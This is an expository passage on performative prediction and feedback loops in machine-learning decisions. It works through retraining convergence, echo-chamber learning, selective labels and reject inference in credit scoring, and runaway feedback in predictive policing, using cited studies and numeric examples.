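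The proof bounds how much one round of retraining changes the distance between two models. If the models are a distance *r* apart, their data differ by at most ε*r*. The loss gradients then differ by at most *L*ε*r*, and the two retrained models are at most *L*ε*r*/γ apart. If ε*L*/γ is below 1, every round brings the models closer together. If it is 0.5, the distance to the stable model at least halves each round and falls to less than a thousandth of its original size after ten rounds. In the coin example, each round multiplies the distance by ε.

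Perdomo and colleagues also used the credit records of 18,357 people to simulate a lender. The simulated applicants adjusted three facts about themselves, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score from the current model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants could change these facts only a little, but did not settle when they could change them a lot. Only the setting with the smallest changes met the theorem's condition, so retraining can also settle when the theorem does not guarantee it.

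The condition excludes sudden jumps, which are common in real institutions. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is always 0 if the prediction is ½ or more, and always 1 if it is less. Each retrained model predicts the last outcome, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Any cutoff can cause such a jump. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. Pupils' actual chance of graduating jumps at that level, so a tiny change in the prediction can change it a lot. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the usual assumptions limiting a model's influence "patently false in practice."

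When the condition fails, better algorithms cannot fully make up for it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once ε*L*/γ rises even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which no efficient method is known or expected. This is a worst-case result, but it holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model.

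Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the institution choose at random among several models. They prove that a random mixture of the models produced by many common training methods is stable as a whole, however the data respond. One such method is to retrain on all past records instead of only the latest. In the example with the jump at ½, an institution that did this would start at 0 and then predict 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, approaching ½. About half the recorded outcomes would be 0 and half 1, so no fixed prediction could have done much better on that record. The mixture is therefore stable, but its later predictions are all badly off, because each is near ½ while the outcome that follows it is certain to be 0 or certain to be 1.

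Reaching stability also takes time. Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their newer method therefore uses few deployments, and the number grows only logarithmically with the precision required.

### Settling on the worst model

Even when the theorem's condition holds and retraining converges, it can converge to the worst model available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct such a case in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In a version with simple numbers, a model is a single number θ, deploying it makes every data point *z* equal to 0.8θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θ*z*. Both *L* and γ are 1, so the condition holds.

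Suppose the institution starts with θ = 1. The data are then at 0.8, and the model with the lowest loss on them is θ = 0.8. Retraining reduces the loss on these data from −0.30 to −0.32. But deploying the new model moves the data to 0.64, where its loss is −0.19, worse than before retraining. In every later round, the new model again has a lower loss on the existing data but a higher one once deployed, as θ falls through 0.64 and 0.51 toward 0. The risk of a model on its own data is −0.3θ², which is highest at 0, the stable point.

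This example is artificial, and an earlier result by Perdomo and colleagues is more reassuring. If the loss is strongly convex and does not change too fast as the data change, every stable model lies within a fixed distance of every optimal one, and that distance shrinks as the model's influence weakens. Miller and colleagues reply that in many settings the guaranteed distance is too large to be informative. In their family of examples, the stable model is the worst one whenever ε, the strength of the model's influence, is between half of γ/*L* and γ/*L*, so retraining can settle on the worst model even when that influence is not overwhelming.

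### Retraining toward a stable signal

Hardt allows the model's influence to be strong and makes a different assumption, that part of every label does not depend on the model. If the deployed model predicts *h* for a certain case, the average label for such cases is

α*f*\* + β*h*.

Here *f*\* is the *stable signal*, α is its weight, and β is the strength of the feedback from the prediction. In Hardt's example, the label is the time a visitor spends watching a video, and the stable signal might be the video's quality. The platform's prediction also affects watch time, because the platform gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch.

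Suppose the platform retrains by minimizing the squared loss plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction. If the current model predicts *f*ₜ, the average label is *m* = α*f*\* + β*f*ₜ. Apart from a constant, the cost of a new prediction *a* is (*a* − *m*)² + δ*a*². Setting its derivative, 2(*a* − *m*) + 2δ*a*, to zero gives *a* = *m*/(1 + δ), so

*f*ₜ₊₁ = (α*f*\* + β*f*ₜ)/(1 + δ).

At a fixed point *f*ₜ₊₁ equals *f*ₜ, and solving for it gives

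*f* = α*f*\*/(1 + δ − β).

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by β/(1 + δ), so the predictions converge to it if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

The table follows the prediction for one case whose stable signal is 1.

| α | β | δ | Starting prediction | Next four predictions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2, 0.34, 0.438, 0.507 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.9, 0.83, 0.781, 0.747 | 0.667 |
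| 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.15, 0.125 | 0.133 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.95, 1.625 | None; they keep growing |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.1, 0.175, 0.231, 0.273 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the top two rows, the model's own prediction has three and a half times the weight of the stable signal, but the effect of the starting point still fades. A model that starts too low and one that starts too high both converge to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.667. Each round of retraining removes 30% of the remaining distance to that value, so retraining corrects an error that was only in the first model.

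A negative β means that a higher prediction lowers the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, give the example of a travel-time forecast that drivers use to choose a route. Suppose rain would add 12 minutes to a trip, but each minute of predicted delay deters enough drivers to cut the actual delay by half a minute. If the forecast at first ignores rain, retraining changes the predicted delay to 12 minutes, then 6, 9 and 7.5, and it eventually settles at 8. That forecast is accurate for drivers, but a road planner who used the same records to estimate the effect of rain on the road would underestimate it by a third.

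The penalty δ is a form of regularization, which developers normally use to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. In Hardt's analysis, it reduces the feedback. With β = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit, while a penalty of 1 makes them settle at 0.4. However, the level at which they settle then depends on the developer's choice of penalty. With β = 0.7, the predictions settle even without a penalty, but a penalty of 1.4 would lower that level from 0.667 to 0.118. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that extra regularization can remove the meaningful stable models altogether.

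For this reason Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers. If one video has a quality of 1 and another 0.5, the predictions for them settle at 0.667 and 0.333, which is good enough for deciding which to show first. The ranking is less helpful to an institution with a fixed cutoff. If the pass mark is 0.5, an applicant whose stable signal is 0.7 would fail, because the prediction would settle at 0.467.

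Even the ranking is reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every case. Suppose β is 0.2 for the better video, which people find by word of mouth, and 0.8 for the worse one, which people watch only when the platform promotes it. The better video then settles at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the worse one at 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Hardt's equations allow for unequal feedback, but they then no longer guarantee the order. The derivation also requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data with a label, which doesn't happen when a lender stops lending to some kinds of applicant.

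### Standing bias and frozen error

Hardt does not apply the formula to biased labels, so what follows is an inference. The stable signal is the part of the labels that does not depend on the model, and the formula does not require that part to be true or fair. If the people who supply the labels have a standing prejudice, that prejudice is part of the stable signal to which retraining converges.

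Imagine a university where readers score applications after seeing the model's suggested score. As in the table, α is 0.2, β is 0.7 and there is no penalty. An applicant with a merit of 1 should settle at 0.667. But the readers take 0.03 off the score of every applicant from one group, whatever the model suggests. For an equally good applicant from that group, each round gives 0.17 + 0.7*f*ₜ, which settles at 0.17/0.3, or 0.567. If the first model treated the groups equally, the gap between them is 0.03 after one round, then 0.051 and 0.066, and it approaches 0.1. That is 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 times, the readers' deduction in a single round. The gap grows because the readers repeat the deduction each round, starting from a suggested score that already reflects the earlier ones.

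Repeated retraining amplifies the error until it levels off, and further retraining does not reduce it. Merit's contribution grows by the same factor, from 0.2 to 0.667, so the bias stays at 15% of that contribution. However, an applicant close to a fixed cutoff loses 0.1 instead of 0.03.

Suppose there are no independent labels and each model trains only on the outputs of the one before. Then α is 0 and β is 1, and with no penalty the formula becomes *f*ₜ₊₁ = *f*ₜ, so every starting rule is a fixed point. If the first model wrongly rejects 60 of 1,000 applicants, the hundredth wrongly rejects the same 60, and each model agrees completely with its training labels. Hardt notes that a language model trained entirely on its own text likewise "does not move."

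In this idealized setting, training a model on its own outputs therefore does not make its errors grow without something more, such as feedback stronger than 1. Finite samples can also do damage because they add random error in each round, which contributes to the collapse researchers have reported in models that generate text and images.

Retraining can correct the error if even a small part of the labels is independent of the model's predictions. In another of Hardt's examples, clicks depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the fixed point is 0.1/0.1 times the signal, or the signal itself. Convergence is slow because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error. About 35% of the original error remains after ten rounds, which take a decade if an institution retrains once a year. Hardt also shows how to recover β from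 successive models.

### When any label may be an echo

In Hardt's formula, every label is a blend of the signal and the model's influence. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) studies a harsher case, in which each label is either the truth or a copy of an earlier model's answer, with no indication of which. Labels can be copies even when a company pays people for fresh ones. The paper cites an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in which 33–46% of workers pasted in a language model's output instead of writing summaries themselves.

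Their *replay setting* is a game played in rounds. In each round, a learner (a training program) proposes a rule and then receives a case with a label. The label is either the true one or the answer that one of the learner's earlier rules gives for that case. The learner makes a mistake if the label is true and its current rule contradicts it, but it is never told how many mistakes it has made.

Suppose the cases are 1,000 exam papers ranked by quality, and the true rule passes every paper from some unknown cutoff upward. If all the labels were correct, the learner could find the cutoff by repeatedly halving the range of possible cutoffs, making at most about ten mistakes.

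Halving goes wrong when labels can be echoes. For example, a learner might start by passing papers 501 and above, then receive paper 600 with the label "fail." There is no earlier rule to echo, so the label is true and the cutoff must be higher than 600. The learner moves its cutoff to 801, so paper 700, which passed under the old rule, fails under the new one. From the third round on, a label can echo either rule. If the second round reveals nothing about paper 700 and the paper arrives after that, either label could be true or an echo, so the learner can't learn from it. Dmitriev and colleagues call such cases a trap region and prove that a learner that creates one can keep making mistakes for as long as the game lasts.

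A conservative learner avoids entrenching its errors. It starts by failing every paper and changes its rule only when a paper it currently fails is labeled "pass." It then lowers its cutoff just enough to pass that paper. Because the cutoff only moves down, all the learner's earlier rules also failed that paper, so the "pass" label cannot have come from one of them and must be correct. The learner therefore never sets its cutoff too low, and each mistake lowers the cutoff by at least one paper.

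This guarantees at most 1,000 mistakes, compared with about ten when every label is true. Dmitriev and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee substantially fewer than 1,000. If papers arrive in random order instead of the worst possible order, the expected number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The conservative learner's only mistakes are failing papers that deserve to pass. An institution could choose the opposite bias by starting with a rule that passes everything.

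For more complicated rules, this kind of caution may be impossible. Suppose the true rule passes papers in two separate ranges, and the learner may only propose rules of that form. Once it has three true passes that are far apart, any two ranges that cover all three must also cover a gap between two of them, where it has no data. It has to guess which gap to cover, and it can keep making mistakes without limit. A learner that is allowed to propose a rule passing only the individual papers it has confirmed makes a limited number of mistakes.

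These results assume an opponent who picks the most misleading label available. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that real models' labels are rarely this misleading, and that real datasets usually contain a few labels that someone has checked. They leave open how much a known number of true labels would help. *Language Generation with Replay* (2026) extends the setting to programs that generate text, where an example may be genuine or one of the program's own earlier outputs.

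In the replay setting, a learner can also remain free of mistakes while learning nothing about the true rule, as Dmitriev and colleagues remark. Suppose the learner fails every paper, and the first label to arrive is a true "fail" for paper 1, the worst of them. If every later label repeats the learner's own earlier output, all the labels are "fail" and match its rule. No true label arrives to contradict the learner, so it makes no recorded mistakes even if papers 2 to 1,000 all deserve to pass.

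## Credit decisions and the refusals that are never tested

A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. If a borrower defaults, the loss appears in the lender's accounts and in the training data for its next model. But when the lender refuses someone who would have repaid, there is no payment history to reveal the mistake, and the file looks just like that of someone it was right to refuse. This is called the *selective labels* problem. Unlike the gradings at St George's, a lender's labels can all be correct and still be misleading, because it has none for the people it turned away.

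A lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to default. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, data from past decisions show only how often the outcome occurs among people whom an earlier decision-maker approved. A model trained on such data therefore estimates the risk of default only among approved applicants.

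### Why only one kind of mistake gets corrected

Suppose a lender will serve any group of applicants whose default rate is at most 10%, and one group's true rate is 8%. The lender tests the group with 50 loans. The chance of exactly *k* defaults is C(50, *k*) × 0.08*ᵏ* × 0.92⁵⁰⁻*ᵏ*, where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* loans out of 50. Adding this up for *k* from 0 to 5 gives 0.79, so there is about a 21% chance of six or more defaults. Six defaults in 50 loans is 12%, which is over the limit, so the lender stops lending to the group. Because it then collects no more data on these applicants, its estimate stays too high.

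Among 100 such groups, the lender would shut out about 21, and its files would show an average default rate of 13.6% for those 21. A trial of 500 loans would cut the risk of wrongly shutting out a group to about 5%. The error therefore mainly affects kinds of applicants the lender has rarely seen.

A group whose true default rate is 12% has about a 44% chance of five or fewer defaults in its first 50 loans, in which case the lender wrongly keeps lending. But each further loan adds evidence, and by the thousandth there is about a 96% chance that the group's running default rate is above 10%. Because the lender corrects its mistaken approvals but not its mistaken refusals, it becomes too cautious over time, even if its first errors were equally likely to go either way.

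Real credit models learn from all borrowers at once instead of keeping a separate tally for each group, so evidence from similar people can help a group the lender has stopped serving. It can also make things worse, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows with a deliberately crude example.

In a version with simple numbers, 90% of applicants are of type A, 10% are of type B, and all of them would repay. The model has one parameter, θ, which can range from 0 to 5. It puts type B's chance of repaying at 1/(1 + *e*⁻*ᶿ*) and type A's at 1 minus that, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is at least 50%. If the lender could see everyone's outcome, training would set θ to 0, which gives both types 50% and approves them all. But suppose the model starts with θ = 0.1. Type A then gets 47.5%, so only type B gets loans. All the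 type B borrowers repay, so retraining on them pushes θ up to 5. The model now gives type B a 99.3% chance of repaying and type A a 0.7% chance.

The lender still refuses the same people, so its wrong decisions are entrenched, and the error in its estimate for type A has nearly doubled even though it has no new data about type A. Nobody in this example changes their behavior in response to the model. Valdrighi and colleagues use the example to prove that retraining only on approved cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows.

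### Reject inference

Lenders have long known that their data doesn't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Many try to fill this gap by assigning outcomes to those applicants, a practice called *reject inference*. The common methods can be compared using a hypothetical group of 100 refused applicants, 8 of whom would default if given a loan. The current model wrongly puts each one's risk at 20%.

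The simplest choice is to discard the refused applicants and train on borrowers alone. The new model will still score future applicants like those who were refused, by extending the pattern it found among borrowers. This assumes that the pattern also holds for people unlike those the lender approved.

A lender can instead treat all 100 refused applicants as defaulters. This assumes that the lender never refused anyone wrongly, and it puts 100 defaults in the training data when only 8 would have occurred. The past decision becomes the label, as it did at St George's. Hospitals often make the opposite assumption. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes medical datasets that count untested patients as healthy. Doctors test too few women for heart disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend testing even fewer.

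A third method extrapolates the score. In the version called parceling, the lender sorts refused applicants into bands by predicted risk and marks a matching share of each band as defaulters. Here it would pick 20 of the 100 at random. Retraining then finds a 20% default rate among the 100, which only repeats the old estimate. The lender may mark 30 instead, on the theory that refused applicants are riskier than borrowers with the same score. This correction helps if the theory is right, but otherwise the new model learns the lender's wrong guess as though it were an observation.

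The fourth method is pseudo-labeling, which developers also use to train AI models. The current model predicts whether each refused applicant would default, yes or no, and the lender records the prediction as the outcome. If anyone with a risk above 10% counts as a defaulter, all 100 applicants are recorded as defaulters, although their estimated risks add up to only 20 expected defaults. In a more careful version, called self-learning, the lender labels only the cases with the most certain predictions, retrains the model, and repeats.

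Extrapolation and pseudo-labeling therefore train the model on its own predictions. Treating refusals as defaults does the same once a model is making the refusals. Discarding the refused applicants adds no false data, but it leaves the model's predictions about them untested.

The same circularity can arise when a lender checks its past decisions. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small businesses in Malaysia, built from approved applicants. Its developers ran it on 264 applicants the lender had refused. It rated 256 of them high risk, 8 medium and none low, and the paper concludes that the refusals were "grounded in genuine credit risk indicators." The result suggests that the lender wasn't refusing applicants at random, but it measures only whether the model agrees with the refusals. Nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have defaulted.

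*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyzes a German bank's records of 9,780 consumer credit applications, of which the bank accepted 4,000. Of those accepted, 169 ended in default. The paper concludes that the data do not determine the quantity that reject inference is supposed to correct. From these counts alone, the default rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from 1.7%, if none of the 5,780 refused applicants would have defaulted, to 61%, if all of them would have.

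The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that, over a cycle of retraining, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of the cases of interest, such as defaults, that a model catches. A model can have high accuracy and low recall because defaults are usually rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that flags nobody is right 95% of the time but catches no defaults.

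### A lender that approved some applicants at random

Testing these methods properly requires outcomes for people the lender would normally refuse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such data from Monedo, a company that made small online loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people its model would have turned down. Of these borrowers, 66% fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the normal way.

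The company's model was therefore useful. Monedo had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. At those rates, the two figures imply that 73–84% of the people it refused would have fallen behind and the other 16–27% would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with ten methods and tested each on the random sample. The table gives results for eight of them. The AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The last column is the share of a lender's loans that would be bad if it approved the 20–40% of applicants the model rates safest.

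| What the lender does about refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Discards them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Treats them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Labels them by a credit bureau's score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Labels them by its own model's score and a cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Gives more weight to borrowers who resemble them | 0.804 | 23.5% |
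| Models approval and default together (two-step Heckman) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Selective self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter gave the worst results, even though most of them would have defaulted. A model trained that way learns partly to predict refusal instead of default. Most of the other methods gave nearly the same results as leaving the refused applicants out.

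The best method was the researchers' own form of self-learning, which shows that a model's guesses about refused applicants can be useful under tight restrictions. A simple model labels only the most clear-cut cases, a more powerful model learns from those labels, and the procedure stops when results no longer improve. It also leaves out the refused applicants who least resemble borrowers, because guesses about them are the least reliable. The method can improve decisions near the boundary of what the lender already approves, but it offers little to a group far outside that boundary.

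The missing outcomes harmed testing more than training. When Kozodoi and colleagues judged models on accepted borrowers alone, the estimated AUC was typically off by 0.12. They cut this error to 0.01 by including refused applicants in the test. They drew each refused applicant's outcome at random, using the risk an earlier model had assigned, and averaged the results over many draws. In their profit calculation, better testing was worth about $29 on an average loan of $375, and better training about $3.

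This remedy also relies on the lender's own opinion. It worked at Monedo because the old scores were roughly right about refused applicants as a whole. If the old model had badly misjudged a group, the made-up outcomes would repeat that error.

More data did not solve the problem either. In a simulation by the same researchers, a lender went through 500 rounds of approving applicants, observing their repayments and retraining its model. The model improved as the data grew, but its bad-loan rate stayed about six percentage points above that of a model trained on every applicant's outcome. A test on the lender's own borrowers put the bad-loan rate at 1.4%, but the true rate for new applicants was 21%.

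### Where corrections for selection fail

Statisticians most commonly correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. If a lender approves 20 of every 100 applicants with a certain profile, each of those 20 borrowers counts five times in training, so that together they also represent the 80 who were refused.

The method becomes less reliable as the approval rate approaches zero. At a rate of 1%, each borrower stands in for 100 applicants, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that one person repays. At zero, there is nobody to weight. Weighting requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is seldom reasonable to assume under selective labels, because decision-makers consistently turn down the cases that look clearest to them. A strict cutoff always violates the requirement,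 since it eliminates even the accidental approvals that eventually corrected the simulated video platform described earlier.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examined 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender that required a credit score of at least 660. Of these, 180,903 (46%) had a recorded score below 660, and none led to a loan. Any estimate of how those applicants would have repaid is therefore pure extrapolation.

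The population used for testing can also change which model seems best. Mansouri compared three models by their average error on the worst 5% of predictions. A model that gave extra weight to defaults did best on accepted borrowers but worst on the estimated outcomes of all applicants. This shows that a lender can't safely choose between models by testing them on its own borrowers, although the estimates depend on extrapolation and so don't settle which model is better.

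More elaborate methods face the same obstacle. Chang and Wiens alternate between guessing the outcomes of untested patients and retraining the model on those guesses, adjusting for how likely each patient was to be tested. For patients who had no chance of being tested, the adjustment vanishes and the model's original guess remains unchanged.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in the missing outcomes with the decision-makers' own judgment. Where experts almost always refuse a certain kind of case, the method records their decision as the true outcome. This makes sense if they agree because of something they know, such as a law that rules out bail for certain charges, but if they share a prejudice, the model is trained on their error. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave that possibility to future work.

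A different failure occurs when loan officers act on information that is not in the file. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. Half have relatives who would help them in a bad month, and 5% of this half would default. The other half have no such help, and 25% of them would default. An officer who learns who has help through conversation approves 40 of the first half and 10 of the second. On average, 4.5 of the 50 borrowers default, or 9%. Since the lender approved half of the 100, weighting counts each borrower twice and estimates a default rate of 9% for the whole group. The true rate is 15%, and among the people refused it is 21%.

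No weighting based on the files can fix this, because the files don't distinguish the two halves. The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the officer had refused people because of a dislike of their accents, those people might have been as safe as the borrowers, or safer.

To test how much missing outcomes distort comparisons between models, Mansouri took LendingClub loans with known outcomes and hid about 55% of them, in a way that depended on whether the borrower had repaid. Comparisons that assumed the hidden borrowers behaved like visible ones with the same recorded facts ranked two models in the wrong order in 16 of 120 cases. Allowing for a difference between hidden and visible borrowers gives a range of possible answers, which is safer but leaves some comparisons undecided.

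A method named after the economist James Heckman tries to account for unrecorded information. It models approval and default together and estimates how closely the unrecorded influences on one are related to those on the other. This requires assumptions about how those influences are distributed, which the lender cannot check for people it refused. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, the method did best when staff overrode the model in more than about 20% of cases. It did very badly when approvals followed the recorded facts. At Monedo, where approval was fully automated, the two-step version was marginally better than discarding the refused applicants, and another version was much worse.

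### When the price of a loan causes the default

Lenders also use predicted risk to set interest rates. Fybish and Susnjak describe how a high-risk rating can fulfill itself, because the bank charges the applicant more and the extra cost pushes them into default. A loan can also make default less likely by giving the borrower cash to get through a difficult period. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) allows for either effect in its model of a bank.

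The size of the effect is hard to measure from ordinary records because lenders charge riskier people more. High rates may also drive away safe applicants who can borrow elsewhere. Karlan and Zinman (2004) designed an experiment to separate these effects. A South African lender mailed 58,000 offers at randomly chosen interest rates, then randomly lowered the rate for some of the people who accepted. Comparing borrowers who accepted the same offer but paid different rates would isolate the effect of the rate itself.

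A larger experiment measured the effect of the interest rate alone. Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, studied 144,000 existing customers of a Mexican bank. From March 2007 to May 2009, the bank charged them randomly assigned annual rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered defaults by 2.5 percentage points, compared with an overall default rate of 19%, but made no difference for the newest customers. Officials at Mexico's central bank had predicted a drop of 8.6 points. Losing a job raised the chance of default by 7.6 points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point rate difference over the same period.

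These figures suggest that charging more for a loan seldom makes a badly wrong forecast come true. Suppose a group's default rate would be 8% at the normal interest rate, but a lender believes it is 20% and adds one point of interest for each of the 12 extra points of risk. If the Mexican effect applies and is proportional, defaults rise by one point, to 9%, and retraining on that result removes most of the lender's error. The effect of price would have to be 12 times as large to confirm the forecast.

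That conclusion comes from one credit card. Castellanos and colleagues note that earlier comparable studies found larger effects. They also calculate that a given loss of cash raised defaults by about the same amount whether it came from interest, higher minimum payments or unemployment. Raising the interest rate should therefore increase defaults more on loans where it adds more to the monthly bill. If the rate is so high that applicants turn down the loan, the lender again learns nothing about them.

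Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that lenders predict default at a stated interest rate instead of default in general. This would separate the effect of the rate from the borrower's underlying risk, but the model can learn that effect only if similar borrowers have paid different rates.

Mistakes in loan pricing can be found by comparing returns, since loans to different groups should earn similar returns if the lender has judged risk correctly. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 by a large American online lender that used software for all its approval and pricing decisions. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3–8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

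The lender did not share its risk scores, so the researchers built a substitute model from the same data. This model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk, which suggests that the lender was charging women too much for their actual risk and Black borrowers too little. Adding sex and race to the model corrected both errors, but American law forbids lenders to use them. This kind of entrenchment is unusual because the data needed to correct the errors exist.

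The audit could detect these errors because the lender had made the loans, but it could not test the refusals. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could turn away minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest, and pass the same test.

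## Policing and crime records that follow the patrols

In *predictive policing*, police use a model trained on past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. If they use the forecast to decide where to send officers, it also affects which offenses enter the next set of records. Unlike a lender, which has a file on everyone it refuses, a police force has no record of the offenses it misses.

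### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an independent estimate of drug use. They built a synthetic population, an invented list of residents that matches the city's census figures, and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs. The estimated rate was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

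Lum and Isaac then fed the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American sellers of such software. The algorithm comes from earthquake research and treats each recorded crime as a shock that makes aftershocks nearby more likely. It divides the city into squares and estimates a daily crime rate for each:

rate = μ + the sum, over past incidents in the square, of θω*e*^(−ω × time since the incident).

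Here μ is the square's long-run background rate, θ is the expected number of aftershocks per incident, and ω is the rate at which the effect fades. The formula has no term for how often anyone was in the square to see a crime.

For each day of 2011, the algorithm selected the squares with the highest estimates to receive extra patrols. Most of these squares were already overrepresented in the records. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

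The records stayed fixed in that test, so it shows an old error passing into a model without any feedback. In a second test, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would raise the number of crimes recorded in a targeted square by 20%, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The predicted gap between targeted and other squares then grew well beyond its level in the first test. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows how amplification could happen but doesn't measure how strong it was in Oakland.

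Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the records concerned possession and that most drug use takes place indoors, often at home. She added that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use being right. PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime at all, explaining in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that police can enforce drug laws selectively. The company thereby accepts that a feedback loop could occur with drug records, but its reply leaves open how far one occurs with burglaries and robberies.

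### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to two areas, A and B, and one officer. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers an incident there, a new ball of the same color goes into the urn.

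The officer's chance of discovering an incident equals the area's true crime rate. The officer is therefore equally observant everywhere, so any distortion must come from the procedure or the starting records. The goal is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each color. If the first discovery happens to be in A, the urn has two red balls and one black, and the chance that the next discovery is also in A rises to 2/3. After that it is 3/4, then 4/5. The chance that the first ten discoveries are all in A is

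1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11.

If the officer chose an area by tossing a coin each day, it would be 1 in 1,024.

The urn eventually settles on a split that depends on luck. If it starts with one ball for each area, every split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With a longer history, luck matters less and the final split stays closer to the one in the old records. The two Oakland areas with the most drug records had 609 and 379 incidents. If their true crime rates had been equal, the patrols would probably have stayed close to a 62–38 split forever, preserving the disparity in the records without widening it.

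The error grows when the crime rates are unequal. If A's rate is 10% and B's is 11%, B has 52.4% of the crime. The table shows where new crimes are discovered at different splits of the patrols.

| Patrols sent to B | Share of new discoveries made in B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 81.5% |
| 95% | 95.4% |

An even split produces the right answer, but the urn then moves past it. Once B receives its correct 52.4% of patrols, it supplies 54.8% of the discoveries, and its share of the balls keeps rising because its share of discoveries is higher than its share of patrols at every split short of 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the urn ends up sending every patrol to B.

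That result describes an infinitely long run, and the drift is extremely slow when the rates are this close. On average, B's records grow by 1.1% for each 1% growth in A's. Starting from an even split, B would reach 90% of the patrols only after A's records had multiplied about 3.5 billion times. The drift is much faster when the rates differ more. If they are 10% and 20% and each area starts with ten records, B reaches 90% of the patrols when the urn holds about 90 records for A and 810 for B, although B has only two-thirds of the crime.

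Discarding old records also speeds up the drift, because each new discovery then makes up a larger share of the remaining records. In Ensign and colleagues' simulation of the two Oakland areas, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Within 1,000 days, nearly every patrol was going to the area with more drug use, which should have received 56.7% of them.

### What residents' reports change

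Police also learn about crime from people who call them, and those calls do not depend on where the patrol went that day. Suppose reports have weight *w* in the records and discoveries have weight 1 − *w*. With crime rates of 10% in A and 20% in B, and a share *y* of patrols going to B, the average daily additions to the urn are

B: 0.2*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*)*y*

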